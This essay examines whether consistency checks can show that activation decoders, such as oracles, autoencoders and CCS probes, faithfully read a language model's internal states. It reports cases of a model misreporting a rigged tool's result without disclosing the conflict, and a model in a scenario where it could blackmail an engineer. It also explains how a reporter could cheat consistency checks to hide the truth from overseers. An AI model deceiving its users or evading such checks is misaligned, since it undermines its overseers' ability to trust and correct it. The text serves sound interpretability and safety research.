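| 46.6% | 94% |
| 22% | 84% |
| 5% | 50% |

The second row is roughly the accuracy of the Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-2-9B oracles. If an oracle gets an obscure question right one time in twenty, strong agreement would raise the chance that its answer is right to only 50%. These figures also assume that right and wrong answers would each pass at the same rate on other tasks as they did here. That assumption is shaky because the ratio depends on very few errors. If 90% of the kept answers had been right instead of 94.3%, the ratio would have been about 10 to 1.

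Bauer and colleagues also suggest using consensus to create training data. A developer would sample many NLA descriptions of one activation, find the topics that most of them share, and train an oracle to answer questions about those topics. This could give the oracle more questions that can be answered from the activation. But it would also turn any shared error into a training label and leave out information that the NLA mentions only occasionally.

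### Claims that recur across tokens

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for agreement between neighboring activations. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on the last ten tokens of each text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the checkable claims from the descriptions and judged them against the text. The researchers then counted how often each claim in the final token's description also appeared in the descriptions of the earlier tokens. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, and the researchers give them more weight when auditing models.

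Recurrence can make a claim more likely to be true and still leave it probably false. In the released NLAs that Lek and colleagues checked, the source text failed to support 76% to 93% of claims. For a recurring claim from one of these NLAs to have even odds of being true, recurrence would have to be about 3 times as common among true claims as among false ones in the best case, and 12 times as common in the worst. This is only a rough guide, because an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false and the recurrence test used a different NLA.

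Recurrence may also partly reflect how vague a claim is. In the same analysis, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad claims, such as that a text concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty, were more often supported than specific details. A broad claim is also more likely to recur, since it fits every token in the passage. To find out whether recurrence predicts correctness independently of specificity, researchers would need to compare recurring and isolated claims that are equally specific.

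Training can encourage vagueness too. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a language model to reward true claims and penalize false ones. A short final phase of this training made the claims substantially more accurate, but using it throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged. If an NLA learns to make fewer specific claims, recurrence and accuracy may well both rise while the descriptions become less useful.

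Some true claims don't recur. On the secret-word task, Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs for Qwen3-8B recovered the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. When Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over a wider stretch of tokens before decoding, the NLAs recovered the word less often.

They found the opposite pattern on a task in which a broken tool led the model to invent a fact or a status. The NLAs were about equally likely to mention the invention at any token in that passage, and averaging over more tokens helped until the window became longer than the passage. So recurrence is a reasonable test for information that the model holds over a whole passage, but relying on it can mean rejecting a true claim about something the model represents only briefly.

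A case study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows the difficulty. They gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception and to something being incorrect, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers took this to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy at that moment and hadn't planned to deceive. That reading is sensible, but a strict rule requiring claims to recur would have thrown out the claim it relies on.

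Another experiment in the paper put Opus 4.6 in a scenario where it could blackmail an engineer. In some runs the model wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA's descriptions of tokens next to that statement didn't mention the suspicion. If a claim doesn't recur in the descriptions of nearby tokens, or fails the consensus filter, that is only weak evidence that it is false.

### From repeated questions to reworded ones

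Repeating a question can only reveal errors that vary from one sample to the next. If a wording makes an oracle answer "No" regardless of the activation, repeated samples will all agree. Rewording the question might expose this error, unless the new wording causes it too.

How much agreement between two wordings tells us therefore depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose an oracle is right 60% of the time under each wording. If its errors are independent, both answers are right 36% of the time and both are wrong 16% of the time. For a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so an answer on which the wordings agree is right with probability

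$$\frac{0.36}{0.36 + 0.16} = 69\%$$

Now suppose there are 20 possible answers and the errors are spread evenly over the 19 wrong ones. Two wrong answers then match only one time in 19, and the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.36}{0.36 + 0.16/19} = 98\%$$

If the two wordings always produce the same errors, agreement tells us nothing, and the probability stays at 60% in both cases.

The secret-word task has many possible wrong answers, which makes agreement better evidence that an answer is correct. Most consistency tests would use yes-or-no questions, where agreement on a wrong answer is much more likely. The consensus filter's ratio of 19 to 1 is therefore probably too optimistic for those tests, even if different wordings don't share errors.

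The data to test this directly may already exist. Torrielli and colleagues asked three differently worded questions about each combination of secret word and prompt. For each oracle, this gives 2,000 sets of activations, each with a known answer and responses to all three wordings. They vary the question in only one analysis, where they resample it jointly with other factors, and they don't report results separately for each wording.

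A fair comparison would keep the number of samples fixed. For each set of activations, the tester would compute agreement once from 18 answers to a single wording and once from six answers to each of the three wordings, then compare how well each measure predicts correct answers, using AUROC. If agreement in the mixed sample predicts better, rewording exposes errors that repetition misses. If it does no better, the wordings may share most of their errors, or the extra disagreement may come from a wording that the oracle answers poorly. Measuring accuracy under each wording would help distinguish these explanations.

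## What a contradiction proves and what else can cause it

A contradiction can prove that an answer is wrong even when nobody knows the right one, whereas agreement only makes an answer more likely to be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) make the general argument in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. If the correct answers to several questions must fit together in some way and a model's answers don't, at least one of its answers is wrong, though we can't tell which. We can also work out how wrong it must be. Finding out why the answers conflict takes more work, because some possible causes have little to do with how well a decoder reads activations.

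### How large the error must be

Suppose a decoder's probabilities of "Yes" are $a$ for a question and $b$ for its negation, and they add up to $1 + V$. If the correct probability for the question is $t$, the correct one for the negation is $1 - t$. The two errors then add up to the violation:

$$(a - t) + (b - (1 - t)) = a + b - 1 = V$$

At least one of the errors must therefore be $\lvert V \rvert/2$ or more, whatever $t$ is. With $a = 0.40$ and $b = 0.07$, for example, $V$ is −0.53 and at least one answer is wrong by about 0.27 or more. If the activation determines the answer, $t$ is 0 or 1 and the minimum is higher, because either the first answer is too low by 0.60 or the second is too low by 0.93.

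The same reasoning gives a minimum error for the other rules:

| Relation between the questions | Violation | At least one answer is wrong by |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities add up to $1 + V$ | $\lvert V \rvert/2$ |
| Paraphrase | The probabilities differ by $g$ | $g/2$ |
| A entails B | $P(A)$ exceeds $P(B)$ by $g$ | $g/2$ |
| Exactly one of $k$ options is true | The probabilities add up to $g$ more or less than 1 | $g/k$ |

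In the six invented car-wash answers, Walk exceeded Travel by 0.15, so at least one of the two is wrong by at least 0.075. Walk, Drive and Other added up to 1.15, so at least one of those three is wrong by at least 0.05. Combining rules can raise the minimum error. Walk and Drive together should not exceed Travel, but they exceeded it by 0.45, so at least one of these three answers is wrong by at least 0.15.

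Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that for any set of probabilities that breaks the rules, there is another set that obeys them and has a lower total penalty however the facts turn out. This holds for squared error and for every other "proper" penalty, meaning one that rewards honest probabilities. For example, replacing 0.60 for Walk and 0.45 for Travel with 0.525 for both lowers the total squared error from 0.463 to 0.451 if the model recommends walking, from 0.663 to 0.501 if it recommends another way of getting there, and from 0.563 to 0.551 if it recommends neither. The improvement can be tiny, and the new answers may still be far from the truth.

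### What the bounds assume

The bounds apply only if the questions are related as the tester claims. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, point out that an ordinary negation can keep the presuppositions of the original statement. "Four children are not playing in some water" still presupposes that there are four children. "The model's recommendation is to walk" and "The model's recommendation is not to walk" both presuppose a recommendation, and in a few of Jo's runs there was none. A decoder that answered "No" to both in such a run could be right. Schouten and colleagues avoid this problem by calling the whole statement correct or incorrect, much like asking "Is it false that...?"

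The bounds also assume that the activations support one coherent set of answers, and that "Yes" means the same thing each time. An activation can leave the recommendation open without causing a contradiction, since answers of 0.5 to a claim and its negation are consistent. But a decoder that answers "Yes" only when the activation settles a claim, in Denamganaï's sense, should answer "No" to both an unsettled claim and its negation. The tester can prevent this by asking which claim is more likely, or by allowing "Unknown" as an answer.

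If both assumptions hold, at least one answer is inaccurate and therefore not faithful. This doesn't establish whether the decoder was reading the activation, which depends on what caused the contradiction.

### Bias, unfamiliar wording and guessing

Response bias can cause a contradiction even when the decoder has read the activation. A decoder with a fixed bias towards "No" may answer "No" to both a question and its negation, yet still score "Yes" higher relative to "No" on the question where "Yes" is correct. One answer is false, but it would be a mistake to call the decoder unfaithful.

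Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested a more general version of this idea on ordinary language models. They assumed that a model has one degree of belief about each case, with log-odds $z$, and that each wording $j$ of a yes-or-no decision has its own offset and scale:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{Yes} \mid j) = \alpha_j + \beta_j z$$

Suppose $z = 2$. A wording with an offset of 0 and a scale of 1 gives a margin of 2, so the answer is "Yes". A paraphrase with an offset of −1 and a scale of 0.25 gives a margin of −0.5, so the answer is "No". The two answers contradict each other even though they come from the same belief.

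Smolin and Wilder asked models for 16 judgments or decisions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including screening patients for kidney disease. For the most capable models, a single number per case was enough to rank held-out responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. The fit was much worse for weaker models, although some of their conflicting answers still looked like one belief expressed on mismatched scales. A tester could apply the same analysis to a decoder by asking it many wordings of a question about many activations. If one number per activation predicts the answers to a wording left out of the estimate, most of the contradictions probably come from the wordings.

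When the answers to a plain question and its negation contradict each other, the bias can come from either question. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) separates the two sources using items to which exactly one of three labels applies, so coherent answers must average 1/3 on the plain questions and 2/3 on the negated ones. One model's pairs of answers summed to 0.054 more than 1 on average, and 0.047 of that excess came from the plain questions. When a model stated its probabilities in words, the excess was almost the same, but 0.046 of it came from the negated questions.

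**Unfamiliar wording.** A decoder may be unable to use a question worded too differently from its training data, as Jo's open question suggests. Its answer to such a question isn't faithful, because the relevant content of the activation didn't produce it. Its answer to the other question may still be faithful.

Difficulty with the word "not" is only one form of this problem. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) found that language models' answers to complementary statements were less consistent than their answers to matched paraphrases. This held for every model tested, whether or not the models were given the evidence. Explicit negation increased the inconsistency for Qwen and Llama but reduced it for Gemma, so trouble with negation can't be the whole explanation.

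A decoder can also interpret the question correctly and still fail to report the answer. Bersia and Gaintseva found such blind spots for secret words in the oracles they tested. Disabling the effect of the oracles' extra training in layers 18 to 23 restored much of the missing word's probability. The oracles were often confident in a wrong word, so a wide margin doesn't rule out a blind spot. The decoder's answers about a missing word are unfaithful, although it may read other words well.

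**Missing information.** If the activation doesn't contain the answer, the decoder has to guess or decline to answer. Oracles usually guess, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that theirs often answers even when its confidence is low.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use* gives an example in which an oracle was asked three questions about the same moment in a model's reasoning, while the model was working on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The oracle mentioned the number of fish caught on the first day when asked what information was missing, the number of fish in a pond when asked what the model was uncertain about, and eggs laid by two hens when asked about alternatives. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, but they are unlikely to all be true of a single puzzle. A decoder that guesses like this is unfaithful even when a guess happens to be right.

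### Questions with two meanings

If a question is ambiguous, the decoder may answer one meaning in one wording and the other in the next, and both answers can be faithful.

The question "Does the model believe it is being evaluated?" can refer to two kinds of awareness. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, a judge checked whether a model's written reasoning recognized that a prompt looks like a test question, and separately whether it suspected that someone intends to test the model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the original Qwen3.5-27B mentioned a test question in 34.5% of replies and an intention to test it in none. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the figures were 0.5% and 14%. The trained model used a section sign to signal evaluation, and this sign was positively correlated with recognizing a test question and weakly negatively correlated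 with suspecting an intention to test.

On an MMLU prompt, a faithful decoder might answer "Yes" to "Does the model think this is a test question?" and "No" to "Does the model think someone is testing it?" A tester who treated these questions as paraphrases would wrongly record a contradiction.

### When the target's own state is incoherent

A contradiction is hardest to judge when the target model's activations support incompatible claims. A faithful decoder should then report the conflict. If the questions allow only "Yes" or "No", it may have to answer "Yes" to both claims, and a consistency test would penalize it for being accurate.

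One example suggests that a decoder can report a conflict. A model had reached two results for the same problem, 168 and 840, and asked which was correct. Jakkli and colleagues offered the oracle four descriptions of the model's state, and it correctly chose the one in which the model was uncertain between two conflicting results. But the nearby text also made the conflict plain, and the oracle was right only 66% of the time across the 15 questions of this kind.

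Schouten and colleagues provide the best evidence that target models can be incoherent. They used truth-value probes, linear probes trained to separate true statements from false ones. They gave four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters a premise such as "December is during the winter for New York", followed by a hypothesis such as "In New York, days are shortest in December". In different cases, they affirmed the premise, denied it, swapped it for an unrelated one, turned it into random characters, or used one that contradicted the hypothesis.

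One probe for Llama2-7b was 92% accurate on science questions when the premise was affirmed. For hypotheses that followed from the premise, the average probability of truth was:

| Text before the hypothesis | Average probability |
|---|---|
| No premise | 0.50 |
| Premise affirmed | 0.75 |
| Premise denied | 0.61 |

If the model accepts what the context says, denying the premise shouldn't raise the probability above 0.50. If it relies on its own view of the premise, the probability should stay at 0.75 despite the denial. The result fits neither pattern. An unrelated premise also changed the probability about 85% as much as the relevant one did, and random characters changed it about 89% as much. Training the probe on statements that came with premises reduced these figures to 56% and 43%.

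Schouten and colleagues acknowledge that the fault could lie in the probes or in the model. They found similar errors with several kinds of probe, so a flaw in one method is a less likely explanation. When they shifted the premise's activations along the truth direction in Llama2-13b, the probability of hypotheses that followed from the premise changed by up to about 10 percentage points, so the model seems to use these directions when it draws inferences.

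Schouten and colleagues changed the target's input and kept the probe fixed, so each version of the premise produced new activations. A decoder consistency test keeps the activation fixed and changes the question. Their results make it plausible that a perfectly faithful decoder would give answers that don't fit together when the context changes. But they don't show that any single activation supports both a claim and its negation, which would excuse a contradiction in a consistency test.

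The probes trained with and without premises seem to have found different directions, which hints that this could happen. The same activation could look true along one direction and false along the other, and a decoder might use different directions for different wordings. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Contradictory behavior by the target doesn't prove that its activation is incoherent either. The fine-tuned models that could name Maria Silva's favorite sport when asked an open question did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions. But Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles could extract some of this information in the yes-or-no format, and they suggest that the target models had trouble using it. The stored fact may therefore have been coherent.

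Without independent evidence, "the target was incoherent" could excuse any contradiction at all.

### Diagnosing one contradictory pair

Suppose a decoder receives activations from just before a recommendation and answers "No" to both of these questions (the numbers are invented):

| Question | Margin | P(Yes) |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it true that the model will recommend walking?" | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| "Is it false that the model will recommend walking?" | −2.6 | 0.07 |

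The tester should first repeat the queries to rule out sampling noise and check the questions against transcripts to rule out ambiguity.

Half the difference between the two margins is 1.1, which favors walking, and half their sum is −1.5, which suggests a pull towards "No". Converting 1.1 back into a probability gives 0.75. Paleka and colleagues derive the same repaired answer for a negated pair, because their method averages the log-odds. Minimizing squared error would give 0.67 instead. The calculation shows what the answer would be if response bias were the cause. The tester still has to establish that it is, because the same calculation can be done on the margins of a decoder that is guessing.

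The tester can run a **neutral baseline** by asking the same two questions about activations from recipes or arithmetic problems. Suppose the average margins are −1.7 and −1.3. Half the sum is again −1.5, so the pull is the same, but half the difference is now −0.2. The lean towards walking has disappeared, which suggests it came from the car-wash activations. If the baseline margins were −0.5 and −2.5, the decoder would be leaning towards walking whatever activation it received, and we could learn nothing about the car-wash activation from its answers.

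The tester should decide beforehand how to interpret every possible result. Jo set two ranges in advance for the share of "walk" answers, 40% to 60% and 70% or more, but the result was 17%, which fell outside both.

**Each wording needs a positive control.** The tester records activations over recommendations that the model has already written, half for walking and half for driving. The margin for the "true" question should be higher on the walking cases, and the margin for the "false" question should be higher on the driving ones. If the margin for the "false" question barely changes between the two, the decoder can't use that wording. If it is higher on the walking cases, the decoder is handling the negation incorrectly. Either way, the tester should discard the "false" question and find another.

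The tester trains a linear probe on activations from the same layer and position, using other runs in which the final recommendation is known. If the probe can predict the recommendation but the decoder's answers match its baseline, the decoder is missing information that the activations contain. If the probe does no better than chance, the information may be absent.

Neither result is conclusive. A failed probe can miss information that isn't arranged along a single direction. A successful one can pick up something else:

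- On one set of reasoning puzzles, *A Model Organism* reports an AUC of 0.931 for a probe of evaluation awareness. Simply checking whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" would have given 0.973.
- Bersia and Gaintseva's probes identified the secret word almost perfectly, but the training and test examples came from the same fine-tuned models. The probes may have recognized the model instead of the word.
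- Jakkli and colleagues' probe for sycophancy reached an AUC of 0.77, against 0.60 at best for the oracle, but they scored it on its own training data.

The probe should therefore face new prompts as well as new runs.

To check for an incoherent target, the tester needs separate probes for walking and for driving, each trained against runs with neither recommendation. A single walk-or-drive probe can't detect a conflict because it counts more evidence for one option as less for the other. Support for two incompatible claims should also tend to produce two "Yes" answers, so the two "No" answers here suggest a different cause.

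| Result | Likely cause | Is the decoder unfaithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Both wordings pass, and the lean towards walking disappears in the baseline | Response bias | No, though its bare answers are unreliable |
| One wording fails its control | Unfamiliar or misread wording | Only in its answer to that wording |
| Both wordings pass and the probe works, but the answers match the baseline | Unread information, such as a blind spot | Yes, on this subject |
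| The answers match the baseline and the probe fails | Missing information and a guess | Yes, on this question |
| People reading the transcript also give conflicting answers | Ambiguous question | Not shown |
| Separate probes support both claims | Incoherent target | Probably not |

Several causes can apply at once. For example, a decoder that is guessing may also be biased towards "No". Removing that bias would make its two answers consistent, but they would still be guesses.

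### A warning or a verdict

There is a strong case for taking every contradiction seriously. An auditor who asked only the first question above would have reported that the model wasn't going to recommend walking, and would have had no reason to doubt it. One more query reveals the problem, without any labeled data. Fluri and colleagues argue that a single violation shows that a model's decisions can't be trusted to be correct every time. This applies to decoders whatever causes the contradiction, because a user who sees only "No" is misled as badly by response bias as by a guess.

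But the same study shows why a contradiction shouldn't settle whether a decoder is reading its input. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine, on 200,000 positions where rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. Its evaluations of the two versions, on a scale from −1 to 1, differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. The engine badly misjudged some of those boards even though it was clearly reading them. Bauer and colleagues' sycophancy oracle is a closer example. Its bare answers were no better than chance, but its margins ranked the cases fairly well.

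When a decoder contradicts itself, it makes sense to withhold both answers and look for the cause, and to count the contradiction against the decoder's reading only once bias, wording and ambiguity seem unlikely. We don't know how much weight it should then carry. We could estimate that failing the consensus filter was only weak evidence of a wrong answer, but a similar estimate for contradictions would require knowing how often they occur in decoders known to read a piece of information and in decoders known to miss it. Nobody appears to have published those rates.

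## Why a consistent decoder can still be unfaithful

If a decoder's answers contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. But consistent answers aren't necessarily correct, because a decoder can give them without using the activations, as long as it bases every answer on the same made-up account.

### Any coherent story passes

Take the six car-wash questions from the exclusivity and entailment tests, and suppose the decoder answers each with a plain "Yes" or "No". There are $2^6 = 64$ possible sets of answers, and only eight are coherent. Four of them are:

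| What the model will do | Walk | Drive | Other | Travel | Close | Walk and Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend walking | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recommend driving | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recommend a taxi | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stay undecided | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The remaining four are the same except for "No" in the last two columns. A consistency test rejects the other 56 sets but doesn't identify which of the eight is right. A decoder that always gave the answers in the driving row would pass the test on every activation, even one recorded on a soup recipe.

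Asking more questions doesn't reduce the number of coherent answer sets. A question whose answer follows from the others, such as "Will the model recommend walking or driving?", leaves the number at eight. A question about a new fact, such as whether the model will mention the weather, raises it to 16.

The argument also covers probabilities. Let $\pi(\omega)$ be any probability distribution over the possible cases $\omega$. The decoder answers each question $q$ by adding up the cases in which "Yes" is right:

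$$P(\text{Yes} \mid q) = \sum_{\omega\,:\,q \text{ is true in } \omega} \pi(\omega)$$

These answers obey the rules for negation, entailment, exclusivity and conjunction all at once, yet the formula doesn't use the activation. So no set of questions about one activation can rule out a decoder that ignores it.

Consistency can still be evidence of faithfulness, but its strength depends on how often an unfaithful decoder would also give consistent answers. Suppose a faithful decoder gives a consistent set of answers 90% of the time. A decoder that answers at random does so 12.5% of the time (8 in 64), so consistent answers favor the faithful decoder over the random one by about seven to one. But a decoder that correctly infers its answers from a made-up story might also be consistent 90% of the time, in which case consistency doesn't help distinguish it from the faithful one. Building a decoder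 on a stronger language model probably makes consistency weaker evidence, since a stronger model is better at keeping made-up answers consistent.

An unfaithful decoder is easy to detect if it gives the same answers for every input, because those answers match the neutral baseline. It is much harder to detect if its answers change with the input but come from the wrong source.

### The ELK report's two reporters

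Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worked through this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (the ELK report), before current kinds of activation decoder existed. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. A predictor forecasts what a camera in the vault will show after a given series of actions. A second network, the reporter, receives the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If a thief is going to tamper with the camera and take the diamond, the video will look normal, but the predictor must represent the tampering somehow in order to forecast that video.

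Christiano and colleagues compare two kinds of reporter that training might produce. A direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and translates it into human terms. A human simulator uses only the actions and the forecast video to infer what a person watching would believe. The two give identical answers whenever people can tell what happened, which includes all of the training data. But if the thief takes the diamond and the video still shows it in place, the translator reports that it is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

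The simulator's answers are just as coherent. It would answer that the diamond is on the pedestal, that nobody has stolen it and that the camera is working. A person who believed the video would hold the same beliefs.

Text inversion is the closest equivalent of the human simulator for an activation decoder. Because an oracle's training labels come from text, it can get every label right by recovering the text and answering as a reader would. Christiano and colleagues also point out that mistakes in the labels favor the simulator over the translator, because only the simulator reproduces them.

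### Consistency as a training signal

One remedy in the ELK report is to penalize inconsistent reporters during training. Its checks compare answers across many inputs. A human simulator handles each input separately, so patterns across inputs might reveal it.

In the report's example, an action that looks harmless helps to corrupt the camera. After this action, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the vault's defenses saving the diamond. People don't understand the action, so they would put each chance at 1%. The video will show a safe diamond about half the time.

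Whenever it does, the simulator reasons, as a person would, that one of two rare things must have happened and that they seem equally likely. Over many inputs it therefore reports tampering about 25% of the time and a successful defense about 25% of the time, but almost never both. Two independent events with those frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a successful defense 1% of the time, and both about 0.5% of the time, as independence predicts. The simulator's answers look suspicious only when considered together.

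Penalizing such patterns would favor the translator, at least at first. But a bad reporter could learn to detect the patterns people check for and adjust its answers to remove them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists. If none did, consistency checks alone would establish the truth, whereas people normally have to choose between several consistent stories by other means, such as preferring the simpler one. Cheating might also take less computation than honest translation, because it depends mainly on how people think, and the predictor's model of the world could be vastly larger than people's.

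They describe this argument as far from conclusive, and think it quite possible that some check would make honesty the easier option. Later proposals had similar problems. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a disguised human simulator that predicts people badly, so testing how well it predicts them can't distinguish it from a direct translator.

Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter is consistent. A direct translator's answers fit together because the relations between them already exist inside the predictor, whereas a human simulator searches for an explanation that fits. They had no precise definition of a "reason" for consistency, but the distinction applies directly to decoders. If an oracle answers "Yes" to both Walk and Travel, the activation may support both answers, or the oracle may have guessed "walk" and inferred the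 second answer from that, and the answers look the same in both cases.

### A probe trained to be consistent

A year after the ELK report, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), an attempt to use consistency to find out what a model knows. CCS trains a linear probe without labels.

It begins with a yes-or-no question and writes out both answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes each version, and the researchers record its activations. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No", and training minimizes

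$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The squared difference penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. The minimum penalizes uncertain answers, since a probe that gave 0.5 to everything would otherwise score perfectly.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for their bias towards one option. On one model, UnifiedQA, an introduction full of wrong answers cut the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not reduce the accuracy of CCS. Burns and colleagues argued that the method finds knowledge because few other features of a language model are likely to satisfy the consistency conditions.

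Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this argument fails. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of words. Let a probe give $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ to questions with the property, and the reverse to all others. For a question with the property, the loss is

$$\left[1 - (1 - 0)\right]^2 + \min(1, 0)^2 = 0$$

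It is also 0 for a question without the property. The probe is perfectly consistent and completely confident, but it detects only whether the number of words is even.

A second theorem covers probes that aren't certain. To reverse a probe's answer to any chosen question, we replace both probabilities with 1 minus themselves. If they were 0.9 and 0.2, they become 0.1 and 0.8. The sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, so the consistency penalty is 0.01 both times. We can turn any probe into one that gives whatever answers we like in this way, and its total loss stays the same. (This holds for a corrected version of the loss that treats the two directions alike.)

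The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice. They ran the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on film reviews, adding "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, which is chance. Of 50 probes trained from different random starting points, many predicted the added word with 100% accuracy.

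They then replaced the random words with an opinion. Each prompt included a character called Alice, who thought the review was positive or negative regardless of its content. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, Alice classified texts by topic and always gave the wrong answer for companies because she disliked capitalism. The prompt never stated her opinion of the text being classified, yet almost half the CCS probes gave the answer she would have given. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that in the first version, the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matched the one in Alice's opinion.

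The consistency loss may not explain CCS's original success. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most and has no consistency condition. The two methods agreed far more than independent methods of the same accuracy would. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, which is their last word, and CCS then picks up the next most prominent difference, which may or may not be knowledge.

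Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more logical rules would exclude trivial features like "Banana" but not the beliefs of other people. Representing what different people believe helps a language model predict what they will write, and one person's beliefs can satisfy all the same rules as the model's own knowledge.

This problem could easily affect decoders. Suppose a user at the car wash mentions that a friend says to walk. The target model is going to recommend driving, but its activations also represent the friend's opinion. A decoder that mistakes this opinion for the model's own would answer "Yes" to "Will the model recommend walking?" and "No" to its negation. These answers would be consistent and based on the activations, but they would describe the friend's opinion instead of the model's.

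The comparison with CCS is imperfect because in CCS each version of the question is a new input to the target model, so the activations change along with the answer. More importantly, CCS selects its probe for consistency, so the probe is expected to be consistent. Oracle training doesn't reward consistency, so consistency there is somewhat better evidence of faithfulness. If developers added a consistency penalty to oracle training, they would probably get more coherent answers, but the consistency test would lose much of its value.

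### Answers from text and from memory

Several experiments suggest that decoders could often get their answers from the text or from their own background knowledge. Li and colleagues took a decoder trained on LatentQA data and asked it about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Both the target model and the decoder were versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers compared the decoder with an ordinary copy of the model that saw only the text and the question.

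They also built a two-step version. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from activations, and then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama along with the question. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Question | Decoder with activations | Original text only | Reconstructed text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
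| Food's country of origin | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The decoder did significantly better than either alternative on the two questions about athletes and significantly worse on the one about food. On average it was no better than a model that read the original text. Text reconstructed from the activations was about as useful as the original, so the decoder could have recovered the text and answered from that, though the results don't show that it did. But when Li and colleagues gave the decoder knowledge that the target model lacked, the decoder tended to answer from that knowledge, which is much more direct evidence of unfaithfulness.

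These answers would probably do well on a consistency test. A decoder that recovers "United States" from the activations and has learned about the country's currency will answer that the currency is the dollar, that it isn't the euro, and that Americans use it to pay for things. The answers are consistent because they are all true, whether or not the target model's activations represented anything about money.

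Background knowledge is especially hard to rule out when the decoder is a copy of the target. Researchers had this problem when they asked an oracle for Qwen3-32B about topics that are censored in China. The target has information about these topics but often gives false answers or refuses to discuss them, so an oracle would be useful if it could reveal what the target withholds. The oracle distinguished sensitive topics from harmless ones every time. However, an ordinary copy of Qwen that saw only the transcript did about as well on most prompts. On prompts about Falun Gong and the detention of Uyghurs, the copy gave more detail than the oracle about what the target had left out.

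The oracle sometimes revealed more with no activations than with the real ones. Its training seems to have weakened the censorship it inherited from Qwen. An auditor who asked it several questions about Tiananmen Square in 1989 might get a detailed and consistent account of what the target was withholding, even though all of it came from the oracle's own weights.

The same researchers took about 2,300 points where a model was about to change course in its reasoning and asked an oracle why. Around 10% of the answers were both correct and specific. They then removed every case where a language model could answer correctly from the preceding text alone, which left about 100 answers, or roughly 5% of the total. So text inversion could account for about half of the oracle's successes on this task, but it can't account for all successes on all tasks, since oracles also recover secret words from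 prompts that contain no clue to them.

These comparisons suggest a baseline for consistency tests. The tester gives the transcript to an ordinary copy of the decoder's underlying model and asks it the same reworded, negated and related questions. If this copy is as consistent as the decoder, consistency on those questions is not evidence that the decoder reads anything beyond the text. Swapping the activations is a stronger test of whether it does.

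### One reconstructed text, many answers

Some decoders use text inversion by design. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. An inverter reconstructs the source text from an activation, without access to any question. A separate question-answering model, whose weights stay fixed, then receives only the reconstruction and the question.

The inverter was trained in two stages, first to reproduce the source text, then to produce reconstructions that preserved more names and numbers and helped the question-answering model answer more questions correctly. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the system scored 0.61 out of 1 on questions about the source text, compared with 0.49 for the best existing method and 0.42 for an activation oracle. Without the second stage, it scored 0.46.

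The comparison may make the new system look better than it is, because the language model that scored the final answers also supplied the rewards in training. The reconstructions also became more repetitive. The share in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 0.6% to 28%.

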